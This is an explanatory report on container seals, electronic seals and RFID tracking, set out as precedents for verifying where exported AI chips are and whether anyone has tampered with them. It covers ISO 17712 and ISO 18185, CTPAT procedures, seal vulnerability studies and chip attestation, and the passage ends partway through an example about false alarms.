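# Container Seals and RFID Tracking as Precedents for Verifying the Location and Integrity of AI Chips

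## What has to be verified, and the terms used

A container seal is a numbered lock, strip or cable that a shipper fastens across the doors of a freight container, so that anyone who opens the doors must break it or leave a mark on it. Customs authorities and shipping companies have relied on these seals for decades. They have since added electronic seals (e-seals), which also report by radio whether someone has opened them, and radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, which a reader identifies by radio. Nobody can watch a container for its whole journey, but the people at either end want to know where it is and whether anyone has been inside.

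Governments now want to know much the same about exported AI chips. They have two claims to test. The location claim is that a chip is where the exporter or buyer declared it would be, and the integrity claim is that nobody has altered it. The findings in an August 2025 amendment on chip security, submitted to the US House of Representatives, mention both tampering and diversion, which is the movement of a controlled product to a place or user its export licence does not allow.

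### AI chips and the controls on their export

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100. They differ from gaming GPUs in their support for massive parallel processing, their high memory bandwidth and their specialised AI circuits, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

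Few buyers handle a bare chip, because it arrives on a module or card with its memory. A server holds several modules, commonly eight, and the servers stack in racks, which fast cables join into clusters of hundreds or thousands of chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes customers who buy directly from Nvidia, from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through distributors and a scattered network of small resellers. An inspector has to know what a given label identifies, because the serial number on a server's case belongs to the case, and the chips inside have their own numbers.

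The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips since 2022. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) summarises the purpose as limiting China's supply, keeping an American technological lead and restricting military uses of AI. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers and enforces the rules. Whether an export is lawful depends on the chip's performance, the country it is going to and who will use it. The same H100 can therefore be legal in one data centre and contraband in another, without any change to its hardware.

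Export controls do not show where a chip goes after it is sold. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) points out that the controls depend on detecting diversion through third countries but provide no way to do so. The think tank CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of around 140,000 AI chips smuggled to China in 2024, with very wide uncertainty.

The licence determines how precise the location claim has to be. Where a rule bars exports to a whole country, it may be enough to know that a chip is still in Malaysia, for example. The newer rules for China require a more precise claim. In January 2026 BIS replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going there, including Nvidia's H200 (Morrison Foerster, *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*). The H200 must pass through a US testing laboratory before it goes to China, so someone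 in the United States has the chips in hand at one point. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out that an owner can redirect chips to another company in the same country after import. A country-level check would not detect this, so the verifier would need to know which building the chips are in and who controls it.

### How the two claims relate

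The location claim and the integrity claim can fail separately. A smuggled chip is usually in working order, because the buyer wants to use it, while a chip that never left its rack may be running altered firmware, the low-level software stored on the device. Scott Best of Rambus, which makes security circuits for chips, draws a similar distinction in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. He says supply-chain managers always asked whether a chip was authentic and whether anyone had modified it, but diversion is a different problem because the people doing it are content to run a genuine chip in a private data centre.

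In practice, verifying location often depends on verifying integrity. A tracker on a freight container gives the container's position, but only an intact seal supports the inference that the cargo is still inside. For AI chips, the leading proposal is ping-based location verification, which narrows down where a chip could be by timing its replies to servers at known locations. A reply is good evidence only if it came from the declared chip and that chip's security functions are intact.

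Neither claim covers what a chip is used for. CSIS reports critics' argument that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat checks on location, users and uses as separate jobs. The container precedent applies almost entirely to location and integrity, since an unbroken seal on a crate of machine tools doesn't show what the buyer will make with them.

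Avellar and Grunewald define verification as obtaining information that determines "with a high degree of confidence" whether someone has violated the controls. They deliberately stop short of requiring certainty. They think a method that a determined smuggler could evade is still worth having if it makes evasion more expensive.

### Holder and verifier

The holder is whoever physically possesses the sealed or tracked item. The verifier is whoever needs to know whether the item has moved or been altered. For example, when a household electricity meter has a seal on its cover, the householder is the holder and the electricity company is the verifier. The householder has unsupervised access to the meter for years and might save money if it ran slow.

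A container changes hands several times on its journey, from haulier to port to shipping line, and most of these firms have no stake in the cargo beyond delivering it. Thieves and smugglers threaten them as well as the customer. Exported AI chips are more like the meter. Their holder is the company running the data centre, which may keep them for years and may be the very party the verifier suspects.

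Writers on compute governance, the use of rules and checks on computing hardware to govern AI, often use the terms "Prover" and "Verifier" instead, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) does. The Prover is the party whose compliance is in question and whose chips can produce evidence of it. "Holder" is a broader term because it includes parties that don't want to prove anything, such as a reseller with a warehouse of diverted servers.

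### The four parts of a seal system

Securing a container with a plain numbered bolt has four parts, and chips need a version of each. The shipper closes the doors and pushes the bolt through the locking hardware, then records its number on the shipping documents. When the container arrives, someone checks the bolt for damage and compares its number with the documents. If anything is wrong, the container is held back.

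**A unique identity.** Each seal needs its own number, because if two seals could carry the same one, a replacement would pass for the original. Chips already have serial numbers, but a number that anyone can copy is weak evidence. *Ohgood: a coordination body for compute governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls for identifiers that are hard to forge and hard to remove, so that removing one would disable the chip or at least be obvious on inspection.

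**A bond to the item.** The bolt passes through the door hardware, so the number belongs to that container as long as the bolt holds. A bond can also be electronic, like the secret key that Nvidia's documents describe on the chip itself. James Petrie, a compute security specialist interviewed by AI Frontiers, says the key is very small and difficult to remove. A sticker is a much weaker bond. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald discuss, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China, and that inspectors were meant to see non-working replicas bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. If the allegation is right, correct-looking identities were attached to the wrong objects.

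A **sign of interference** on a container is a cut bolt, a scratch, or a number that does not match. On a server it might be a damaged label or an opened case, and on a powered-up chip a failed cryptographic check. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, proposes that inspectors choose a random sample of chips by their identifiers, get access to them from the data centre's operator, and examine them for tampering.

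The **reader** is the person or machine that does the checking, but someone must have the authority to act on a bad result. The reader also needs a record to check against. Avellar and Grunewald note that an inspector can confirm that the right chips are present only with a list of the chips that should be there. They consider BIS, the exporting company, or an independent auditor accredited by BIS as the reader, though no accreditation scheme for such auditors exists yet.

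Attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it is running, supplies parts of this system electronically. Ansari describes how this works on the H100. The manufacturer fuses keys into the GPU, the chip checks at start-up that its firmware carries a valid signature, and a separate processor can then verify a signed report. The key both identifies the chip and ties that identity to it, and a report that fails the check is a sign of interference. Someone still has to request the report and respond to it.

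Chip attestation and container seals cover nearly opposite periods. A seal protects goods in transit, and the receiver removes it on delivery. Attestation can begin only after a chip is installed, because a chip in a crate has no power or network connection. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that ping-based checks, which depend on attestation, therefore give little visibility while chips are being shipped or stored in a warehouse.

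### Evidence, resistance and response

Three terms describe what a protective device does about interference, and writers do not always keep them apart.

*Tamper-evident* means built so that interference leaves a sign an inspector can find. A jam jar lid whose centre pops up once it has been opened is tamper-evident, but it does not stop anyone from opening the jar.

*Tamper-resistant* means built so that interference is slow or difficult. A household safe is tamper-resistant, but a thief with enough time and the right tools will get in.

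A *tamper-responsive* device is built to detect interference and react to it. For example, some cash-transport boxes stain the banknotes with dye when forced open, and a device that protects digital secrets can respond by erasing a key.

A single product may combine these properties. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a secure enclosure around an AI chip and a second processor that monitors it. According to Ansari, an attempt to break in would wipe the secrets inside and could permanently disable the chip. A detector that needs electrical power, however, may offer no protection in an unplugged machine. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses an enclosure that avoids this problem by deriving a cryptographic key from its own physical structure, so that damage to the enclosure destroys the key without the need for a battery.

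Detecting interference, unlike preventing it, helps only if someone looks in time and can act on what they find. A customer who receives a container with a broken seal can refuse it, count the goods and make a claim. An agency that learns of a diverted AI chip probably cannot get it back, but it has a reason to investigate the seller and refuse the next licence. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that their methods detect violations and need to be backed by investigators and penalties.

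Ansari thinks AI hardware governance should aim for tamper evidence rather than absolute tamper-proofing. There are good practical reasons for this. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice, and AI chips are hard to enclose because cooling and very fast data connections have to pass through the walls. The case against is that someone has to inspect the chips to find evidence of tampering. Baker and colleagues observe that signed certificates from declared chips don't cover a country's undeclared clusters. Chips that blocked forbidden work could fill that gap wherever they were, but Baker and colleagues add that such chips face major technical challenges and serious tradeoffs. A milder proposal, geofencing, which disables or restricts a chip outside an approved area, shows one of the dangers. Tao Burga of the Institute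 for Progress, a think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that a remote shutdown capability could create new security vulnerabilities, whereas verification alone adds little for an attacker to exploit. The proposals closest to use are mostly ones that detect violations rather than prevent them.

### Who has compared chips with sealed containers

Hardly any published work cites freight container seals or RFID tracking as a precedent for verifying AI chips. Writers on compute governance usually cite nuclear inspection instead. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) call the seals of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the most significant precedent for detailed inspection of hardware. IAEA inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each seal has a unique identifier, and the inspectors examine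 it for tampering when they visit. This example includes all four parts of a seal system but doesn't mention freight. For tracking the location of chips, Wasil and colleagues cite nuclear records and an American law on tracing prescription drugs by the package. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends tamper-evident seals for AI chips in a single sentence, alongside accelerometers, and its larger comparison is with fissile material.

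Other authors borrow from freight practice without discussing seals. In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, Harithas would require exporters to use preapproved logistics providers and digital waybills. The providers would report to BIS any consignment that failed to arrive within a set time. In the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era of "trusted trade"*, Kit Conklin uses the language of trade facilitation to present a bill that would require location verification for exported chips. Avellar and Grunewald want auditors to compare carriers' container-tracking data and bills of lading with the export licence. Ansari mentions RFID once, to say that it is easier to fool than timing a chip's replies.

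No published work on compute governance appears to compare container seals with AI chips at any length. The closest comparison is a passing remark in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering that companies used to send employees along with a production run to "account for every sealed crate". The publication treats this as an expensive practice that better technology can replace.

That is a little surprising, because the two kinds of seal share some of their engineering. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that supplies tamper-detection technology to the IAEA, developed its SecuritySeal for containers and doors in general, and cites cargo as a use. The nuclear precedent also depends on much that chip exporters lack, above all a state that has agreed to admit inspectors. Most exported chips travel as commercial freight to private companies.

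American officials have already tried tracking AI chips with devices like those used in freight. The Nation's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* describes a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips that had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers.

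## Mechanical seals and the ISO 17712 standard

A bolt seal consists of a metal rod with a head at one end and a locking body that closes over the other. Once the rod is locked through a container's door hardware, removing it usually takes heavy bolt cutters. The international standard for bolt seals and other mechanical seals is ISO 17712, set out in *Freight containers* (2013) from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The standard covers the seal as a product and leaves its handling to shippers, carriers and customs authorities. In the United States, official instructions on handling come from the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), a voluntary programme in which US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) offers companies quicker treatment at the border in return for tighter security.

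### One bolt seal from factory to destination

The manufacturer marks each seal with a unique number and the manufacturer's name or logo. ISO 17712 requires these markings to be permanent and impossible to change without leaving obvious, irreversible damage. Without the number, nobody could tell the original seal from a replacement.

The company that buys the seals counts them on arrival, logs them and locks them away where only authorised staff have access. CTPAT's *Seal Security Procedures* (2021) also requires managers to audit the stock against the log and the shipping documents. ISO warns that seals are much more vulnerable before they are closed than afterwards. Tampering at that stage generally requires help from someone inside the supply chain, usually at the shipment's point of origin. If a company doesn't count its seals, someone can take one with a genuine number without the company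 noticing.

Before loading, staff inspect the empty container. CTPAT's *7-Point Container Inspection Checklist* (2021) covers the outside and undercarriage, the doors, the two side walls, the front wall, the roof and the floor, with an eighth check of the fan housing on refrigerated containers. Staff also examine the handles, rods, hasps, rivets and brackets that hold the doors shut, because an intact bolt is little evidence that the doors stayed closed if a bracket is loose.

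CTPAT members have to seal the container immediately after loading. Only a designated employee with seal training may fit the seal, while a second person watches. The bolt should go at the bottom of the centremost vertical bar on the right-hand door, if the container has a fitting there, and not on the door handle. The employee then does a four-part check called View, Verify, Twist and Tug. *C-TPAT Seal Inspection*, from the American retailer Kohl's, describes this as looking at the seal and the locking hardware, comparing the seal number with the shipping documents, and turning and pulling the seal to make sure it stays on. CTPAT also recommends photographing the seal and sending the photographs to the destination. In ISO's view, fitting the seal correctly matters at least as much as choosing the right one, because even a well-chosen seal gives no security if it is fitted incorrectly.

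Before the container departs, the shipper puts the seal number on the bill of lading (the transport document that describes the cargo) and sends the number to the consignee (the company receiving the goods). CTPAT recommends printing the number electronically, since someone who swapped the seal might otherwise change the paperwork to match. A shipping line bringing cargo to the United States must also send all seal numbers to CBP 24 hours before loading at the foreign port, a requirement CBP restated in *Container Seals on Maritime Cargo* (2008). The consignee and CBP then have their own copies of the number, which nobody along the route controls. Without a recorded number, the consignee can't tell whether an unbroken seal is the one the shipper applied.

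Each time the container changes hands, the new carrier should check that the seal is intact and that its number matches the papers. Drivers repeat the inspection after every stop and record it. CTPAT recommends a "last chance" check in high-risk areas and immediately before the border. *Supply Chain Security* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains that a security breach is possible whenever responsibility for a shipment passes from one party to another. Checking at handovers narrows down when a breach happened and who had the container at the time, though it doesn't prevent the breach. If the carriers skip these checks and the consignee finds a broken seal, every firm along the route can blame the one before it.

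Some seals come off for legitimate reasons, such as when a customs authority opens a container in transit. Someone then has to fit a new seal and record its number. The driver must tell the dispatcher at once who broke the old seal and what the new number is, and the shipper enters the replacement in the log. If that message doesn't get through, the consignee can't tell a lawful inspection from a burglary.

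At the destination, the consignee repeats the four-part check before cutting the bolt, because cutting it could destroy evidence of tampering. If the seal number is wrong or the seal shows signs of tampering, CTPAT requires the company to hold the container, investigate, and notify CBP, the relevant police and any affected business partners.

Much depends on the shipper, which buys and stores the seals, inspects the container, attaches the bolt, and supplies the number that everyone else checks against. If the seal passes every later check, the consignee knows that probably nobody has opened the doors since the shipper closed them. The checks don't show whether the shipper packed what it declared, and CTPAT addresses that by vetting the companies themselves. An agency that relied on seals for AI chips would likewise have to decide how far to trust the exporter.

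### Strength classes and tests

ISO 17712 sorts seals into three classes. A person can easily break an indicative seal by hand or with a simple snipping tool. A security seal offers limited resistance and takes lightweight tools to remove. A high-security seal uses metal or metal cable and is meant to delay an intruder. The letter I, S or H on the seal gives its class.

An accredited independent laboratory determines the class by trying to break 25 samples, chosen at random from stock that is ready for sale. It uses five samples in each of the tensile, shear and bending tests and ten in the impact test, which it carries out at two temperatures. ISO sets these thresholds:

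| Test | Indicative | Security | High-security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensile: load to failure | below 2.27 kN | 2.27 kN | 10.0 kN |
| Shear: load to failure | below 2.224 kN | 2.224 kN | 3.336 kN |
| Bending, flexible seals: cycles to failure | below 251 | 251 | 501 |
| Bending, rigid seals: bending moment to failure | below 22 N·m | 22 N·m | 50 N·m |
| Impact, at 18 °C and at −27 °C | below 27.12 J | 27.12 J | 40.68 J |

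In the tensile test, a machine pulls the seal apart in the direction opposite to the locking direction. Ten kilonewtons (kN) is roughly the weight of a one-tonne load. The shear test imitates bolt cutters by closing two hardened blades on the weakest section of the seal. In the bending test, the laboratory bends a flexible seal back and forth through 180 degrees until it fails or reaches 501 cycles, and levers a rigid seal over to measure the force it withstands.

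In the impact test, a four-kilogram weight drops onto the locking mechanism five times from each of a series of increasing heights. The test ends when the seal fails or survives five blows at 40.68 joules, which requires a fall of just over a metre. A second set of seals goes through the same test with both the seals and the apparatus in a cold chamber.

A product's worst test result determines its class. If 24 samples reach the high-security values and one reaches only the security value, the product is a security seal. Indicative seals don't need strength tests because, by definition, they can be broken by hand. The laboratory has to repeat the tests every two years, or sooner if the manufacturer significantly changes the design or materials.

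A high-security seal must withstand more than four times the pull of a security seal, but only one and a half times the cutting force. It is meant only to delay an intruder who has the right tool.

The standard also requires the metal parts of a bolt seal to be at least 18 millimetres across at the relevant point, because shipping lines in the working group had reported recurring trouble with 17-millimetre seals. These could come off containers with worn door hardware without breaking. A seal that comes off intact is worse than one that is cut, because it may show no sign of having been removed.

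### Evidence of tampering and the maker's own conduct

ISO calls the ability to reveal interference the fundamental function of any seal, but the strength tests don't measure it. ISO also cautions that the three class names imply no difference in security against tampering. It treats a seal as defeated only when someone has opened or removed it and then replaced or rebuilt it without leaving detectable evidence. A thief who cuts the bolt and takes the cargo has not defeated the seal, because the next person to look will see that it is gone.

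Evidence of tampering may be a change of colour or surface texture, a crack, a dent or an abrasion. It has to be recognisable in ordinary conditions without a magnifying glass, which is sensible because people check seals in freight yards, perhaps through salt, grease or ice.

To earn the H mark, a seal must pass the strength tests and have documented tamper-evident features. An outside laboratory measures strength against fixed numbers. The manufacturer arranges the tampering tests itself, every two years and on seals made for sale, and an accredited outside auditor reviews its methods and results. ISO sets no numerical measure for tampering because, it says, anyone with enough time, motivation and resources can tamper with any product, and laboratory attempts to measure how long a seal resists tampering have had little practical value in setting standards. The reasoning is fair, but it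 leaves buyers without a score for comparing tamper evidence like the one they have for strength. Government agencies and genuine private users may ask to see the audit documents.

Annex A of the standard covers the manufacturer's security. The seal maker Mega Fortris counts over two dozen required practices in it, including risk assessments of the factory and controls on who can enter production and storage areas. An accredited auditor has to certify compliance before a manufacturer may mark its products I, S or H. The factory is audited as well as its products because a strong, clearly numbered bolt offers little protection if someone can leave the building with a duplicate. Chip makers that put secret keys into their processors have a similar duty to protect the identities they issue.

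Other marking rules depend on who will use the seal. Customs organisations may require their own approved marks on seals for goods under customs control. A private company's seal needs a clear unique number and may carry the company's name. A bar code is optional. On a reusable device, the number should be on the part the user cuts off, so that nobody can reuse the number.

ISO first issued these rules in 2003 as a Publicly Available Specification, a faster type of document that needs less agreement among members than a full standard. ISO's *Freight containers* (2003) cited an immediate need for guidance and drew on material from customs organisations, national testing bodies and the World Customs Organization. Its strength thresholds were almost the same as today's. A full standard followed in 2010, and the present edition replaced it in 2013. ISO confirmed that edition on 13 December 2023,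 and its catalogue lists it as current. The British standards body BSI lists ISO's *Freight containers. Mechanical seals* (2013) as current but under review, so a revision may come.

The standard's stated purpose is to help determine whether someone has entered a container through the doors. It does not cover entry through the walls, roof or floor, which is one reason for the seven-point inspection. Some equipment, such as open rack containers, can't usefully take a seal. ISO says a seal will "only be as good as the system into which it is introduced" and can be effective only if users select, store, apply, record and inspect it properly, but the standard does not cover these practices.

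### The American requirement and CTPAT

The United States made ISO seals compulsory more or less by default. A law of October 2006 required the Secretary of Homeland Security to set minimum standards for securing containers bound for the country and to issue an interim rule within 180 days. Congress added a fallback in August 2007. The amended text, in the United States Code's *Container security standards and procedures* (2019), required all such containers to meet the ISO specification by 15 October 2008 if the department had not issued the interim rule by 1 April. The department did not issue it, and the fallback took effect.

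In its notice of August 2008, CBP applied the requirement to all loaded containers arriving by sea, including those that stay on board for another country. Tanks, open-top containers and custom-built units that can't accommodate such a seal are exempt. If a container arrives with no seal, or with one that does not meet the specification, CBP may impose a civil penalty on the party responsible. The notice does not list a compliant seal with the wrong number as a violation, but a separate rule requires seal numbers to be sent in advance, so CBP can check them against the seals themselves.

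Neither the statute nor the notice specifies a strength class. Carriers may be stricter. The shipping line Ocean Network Express calls for high-security seals in its customer notice *Container Security Seal Standards*, which also mentions recent penalties for missing or substandard seals. The law still refers to the Publicly Available Specification, although its last version, ISO's *Freight containers* (2006), has been withdrawn. This matters less for CTPAT members, because the programme requires seals that meet the current edition of ISO 17712. Gogoll's *Transition to New C-TPAT-Compliant High Security Seals* (2014) reported that the 2013 edition took full effect for manufacturers on 15 May 2014 and applied to all participants.

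CTPAT began in November 2001 and had almost 11,000 participants in August 2025. Participants accounted for over 51% of US cargo imports by value in fiscal year 2023, according to GAO. Members must have detailed written seal procedures and review them at least once a year, and CBP's specialists check their practices. The main benefit for members is that CBP examines less of their cargo.

The programme's low incident count is poor evidence about seals. GAO counted about 215,000 security incidents in the cargo supply chain in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, such as seizures of drugs or counterfeit goods, and CTPAT participants were involved in about 2,200 of them, or 1%. But express delivery companies accounted for 81% of all incidents, so most of the comparison has little to do with sealed sea containers. The CTPAT figures also left out incidents that field offices recorded or companies reported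 themselves, and they don't separate cases of seal tampering from cases where the contraband was already inside when the doors closed. GAO also found that CBP had not carried out the annual reviews of CTPAT's security criteria that the law requires (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2026).

### How seals fared in vulnerability assessments

The best-known evidence on whether seals reveal tampering comes from Roger Johnston, who led the Vulnerability Assessment Team at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory and later a similar team at Argonne National Laboratory. His teams tested whether someone could get past a seal without an inspector noticing.

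*Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, an early paper by Johnston and Garcia, covered 94 passive and electronic seals developed by companies or the US government, most of which were in widespread use. The researchers learned how to defeat every one. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (2002) then reported on 198 seals, from simple, inexpensive ones to expensive high-tech ones. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco devised and demonstrated 289 attacks, at least one for each seal, and defeated all the seals quickly with low-tech methods available to almost anyone.

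The teams' count later reached 244 kinds of seal, with prices that varied by a factor of 10,000. Over half were in use for critical applications, and about 19% had some role in nuclear safeguards. Johnston and colleagues found that cost was a poor guide to effectiveness, and that high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many low-tech ones. Across the 244 kinds, the correlation between a seal's price and the time it took to defeat was only about 0.1.

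These results show what is possible, but not how often thieves or smugglers succeed. The assessors needed only one method that worked for each seal, and they had time to look for it. *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) acknowledges that clients are rarely willing to pay for rigorous testing of attacks and countermeasures, which is expensive and hard to make realistic. It also argues that great realism is probably unnecessary when an attack is simple, quick and cheap, as most are. That is reasonable when the aim is to show that a weakness exists, but such tests don't give a failure rate for a port or shipping route.

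The 2002 paper predates the first ISO specification, so it can't have covered the certification for tamper evidence that high-security seals now need. Newer seals may well be better, but Johnston expects that it will always be possible to defeat any seal. ISO's remark about time, motivation and resources is close to the same view.

ISO and Johnston disagree more clearly about what a seal should be. ISO gives higher classes to seals that are harder to break. Johnston thinks a lock should resist entry and a seal should record it, and he regards a device meant to do both as a compromise that is neither the best seal nor the best lock for a given use. He accepts that strength tests are useful, but they are not vulnerability assessments. A shipper who buys the strongest bolt seal on the market may get a good barrier without getting better evidence of tampering.

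In Johnston's view, defeating a seal mostly means fooling people, even when the seal is electronic and a machine reads it, so the inspector matters at least as much as the seal itself. The 2002 paper called for better training in detecting tampering, more awareness of seals' weaknesses and better procedures. It also found that simple changes to a seal or how it was used could often make it much more effective, but users almost never made them. ISO also recommends training, because different types of seal show interference in different ways. An inspector who has only learned to match seal numbers may miss these signs.

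Johnston also proposes "anti-evidence" seals, which store a piece of information when the user fits them and erase it as soon as someone opens the container. An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until somebody inspects it, and an intruder can try to hide that evidence in the meantime. With an anti-evidence seal, the missing information shows that the container was opened, so the intruder has nothing to hide. One prototype was fully reusable, and its parts cost under eight dollars. It would also expose an inspector who claimed to have checked the seal but hadn't. Such a seal is tamper-responsive, like some of the enclosures proposed for AI chips.

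Defenders of container seals can answer that nobody relies on a seal alone. ISO calls the seal one element in a security system, and GAO describes CTPAT as part of a layered approach. CBP scores each arriving shipment for risk and selects cargo to examine, regardless of the seal's condition. A photograph, a driver's record or an X-ray may still expose an intruder who gets past the seal. Johnston would accept much of this. He criticizes people who reject seals because they can fail, and he thinks seals can detect tampering effectively if people use them intelligently and diligently.

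How much the other layers help depends on who controls them. A passing thief has to get past the seal, the paperwork and the next driver's inspection separately. An insider who keeps the seal store, fits the bolt and fills in the documents faces far fewer obstacles, which is why CTPAT asks for a witness at the sealing, audits of the seal stock, and a copy of the seal number held by someone at the destination.

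## Electronic seals and intrusion sensors

Someone has to inspect a bolt seal in person. An electronic seal adds a small radio, usually with a battery, and records when it was closed and whether it has been opened since. A reader at a port gate can collect this record as the container passes. ISO published the international standard for these devices, ISO 18185, in 2007. It requires them to be as strong as high-security mechanical seals, so the electronics supplement the bolt.

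### How an e-seal works

The shipper fits the bolt or cable of an electronic seal in the same way as that of a mechanical seal, and electronics in the seal body register whether it is in place. McCormack, Jensen and Hovde's *Evaluating the Use of Electronic Door Seals (E-Seals) on Shipping Containers* describes two products they tested in Washington State between 2001 and 2008. The first recorded tampering if anyone removed its locking pin from the seal body without first deactivating the seal. The second combined a metal U-bolt with an optical fibre and recorded tampering if the fibre broke.

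Under ISO 18185, a seal is always in one of three states: "open and unsealed" before use, "closed and sealed" once the bolt or cable is in place, and "opened" after someone removes or breaks it. The seal also records the dates and times of sealing and opening from its own clock, which may drift by no more than five seconds a day. The consignee can compare the time of opening with the handover records to work out which firm had the container.

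To save its battery, the seal sleeps until a reader sends a wake-up signal. The reader then broadcasts a command for either all seals in range or only the opened ones to identify themselves. Next it can address a single seal by its number and request its status or the events in its log. The reader can then command the seal to go back to sleep. Otherwise the seal does so automatically, normally after 30 seconds. The seal can also send an alert without being queried. Every seal must support both long-range frequencies, 433 MHz and 2.4 GHz, but a reader may support only one.

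ISO makes these data fields mandatory:

| Field | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Tag number | 32 bits | Serial number, fixed at manufacture |
| Manufacturer | 16 bits | Maker of the radio component |
| Seal status | 2 bits | Unsealed, sealed or opened |
| Battery status | 1 bit | Whether too little charge remains for another trip |
| Time sealed | 32 bits | From the seal's clock |
| Time opened | 32 bits | From the seal's clock |
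| Protocol and version | 24 bits | Which rules the message follows |

The tag number and manufacturer number together identify the seal. Each message ends with an error-checking code, which lets the reader discard garbled transmissions but does not show who sent the message.

The battery has to last for two years in storage and then for a trip of up to 60 days. The low-battery flag matters because a seal that does not reply may have a flat battery or may be missing.

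ISO requires readers to obtain a reading at least 99.99% of the time, with 99.998% accuracy, from containers moving at up to 50 km/h on roads and railways. Even this demanding standard would have allowed almost a thousand missed readings if each of the 9.8 million containers that arrived at US ports in fiscal year 2009 had passed one reader.

Checking a seal takes three steps: identifying the container, reading the seal's identity and status, and deciding whether it is the right seal. ISO 18185 covers only the second step. ISO acknowledges that a reader can't always match a seal to its container when several containers pass together. In that case, it accepts a reading showing that no seal in the group is missing or opened. The shipper still has to record which seal went on which container, as with a plain bolt seal.

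### Read-only and used once

A reading device can collect data from an e-seal but can't change it. The manufacturer permanently programs the seal's identity, and after that only the seal itself adds entries, such as the time it was opened. ISO requires the event log to be permanent so that nobody can accidentally or fraudulently alter the evidence.

Customers also wanted the seal to do only one job. Craig Harmon, who edited one part of the standard, explained in Port Technology International that container users wanted a permanent tag to identify the container, a separate tag for the shipper's cargo data, and a disposable seal to detect intrusion, rather than one device for all three. Separating the seal from the cargo tag is sensible because evidence of tampering must not change when the cargo data is updated for each trip.

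Using each seal only once improves security and avoids the work of recovering it. A later proposal to ISO for smartphone-readable seals explains that the existing standards make seals non-reusable so that they will show tampering. McCormack and colleagues tried a seal with a reusable body and found that somebody would have to remove it, maintain it, store it securely and account for it between trips. It also needed shielding from readers when not in use. At the Detroit border crossing, officials kept several seals in the customs booths, where the fixed readers repeatedly detected them.

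### What the standard authenticates

The part of ISO 18185 on data protection requires little. ISO treats everything the seal transmits as public, so the seal sends it unencrypted. The manufacturer must protect the stored data from alteration but may choose the method. It must also be able to tell, with the seal in hand, whether the mechanical and electronic parts are genuine. But the standard does not require a way to authenticate a seal by radio.

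A message reporting an intact seal therefore shows only that some device sent the right data, not that the device is the seal the shipper fitted. To confirm that, someone has to recover the seal and send it to the manufacturer, which may help an investigation but not an officer at a gate. Attestation from an AI chip is stronger evidence of which device sent the report, because the chip signs it with a secret key.

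In December 2004, Motorola objected that the draft standard had no security for the data on the tags. A special group met 13 times over the following months and identified 11 vulnerabilities, including the risk that seals could be copied or imitated. According to Harmon, the working group concluded in April 2005 that the standard should require a way to authenticate transmissions.

One argument against Motorola's changes was that they could raise the price of a seal by 50 to 200%, an estimate from Harmon reported in RFID Journal's *ISO Reconsidering E-Seal Specification* (2005). Savi Technology, which already made e-seals, considered the changes unnecessary, while a director at the shipping company APL thought Motorola had raised some valid issues. The 2007 edition was, by its own description, a first generation, and it deferred electronic authentication. ISO has since confirmed that edition,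 so the standard still lacks electronic authentication.

### Trials on the road

The Washington State trials involved 257 containers bound for Canada, most carrying farm produce and the rest car parts. Customs needed proof that the goods had left the United States, and the shipping line APL had been paying fines because of misplaced paperwork. An automatic reading at the border could provide that proof.

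The seals had worked well in preliminary tests, but some readers on the motorway failed to detect them at normal traffic speeds. After the manufacturer changed the transmission system, every reader in the first trial detected them. Staff also had trouble installing and programming the seals, and roadworks and vehicle collisions disabled some readers.

McCormack and colleagues estimated that, for one container crossing the United States from Mexico to Canada, e-seals reduced staff time from about 140 minutes to 31 and labour cost from $60 to $14. These estimates rest partly on interviews and leave out the cost of installing readers. The trials also tested reading and paperwork rather than resistance to intruders, so they are better evidence that e-seals can speed up a border crossing than that they can detect a break-in.

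### Door sensors and false alarms

An e-seal, like a bolt seal, protects only the doors. A door sensor inside the container can detect the doors opening even if the outside seal stays intact, and a six-sided sensor is meant to also detect entry through the walls, roof or floor. Ralph Basham, then head of CBP, favoured six-sided detection. According to FreightWaves' *DHS to soon issue specs for electronic container security device*, he said in early 2007 that he had seen many containers in ports with welded repairs, and that knowing the doors had stayed shut was not enough.

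By then CBP had tested a door sensor from General Electric for more than two years and was unhappy with its false alarms and the fixed readers. When CBP searched the market again in December 2007, only General Electric's device showed promise. According to GAO, further tests still produced so many false alarms that CBP officials expected an unmanageable workload. General Electric stopped making the device before CBP could test a revised version.

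A sensor can be right almost all the time and still cause this problem. Take an illustrative case in which 1,000,000 containers arrive and intruders have opened 100 of them. The sensor catches 95% of the opened containers and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

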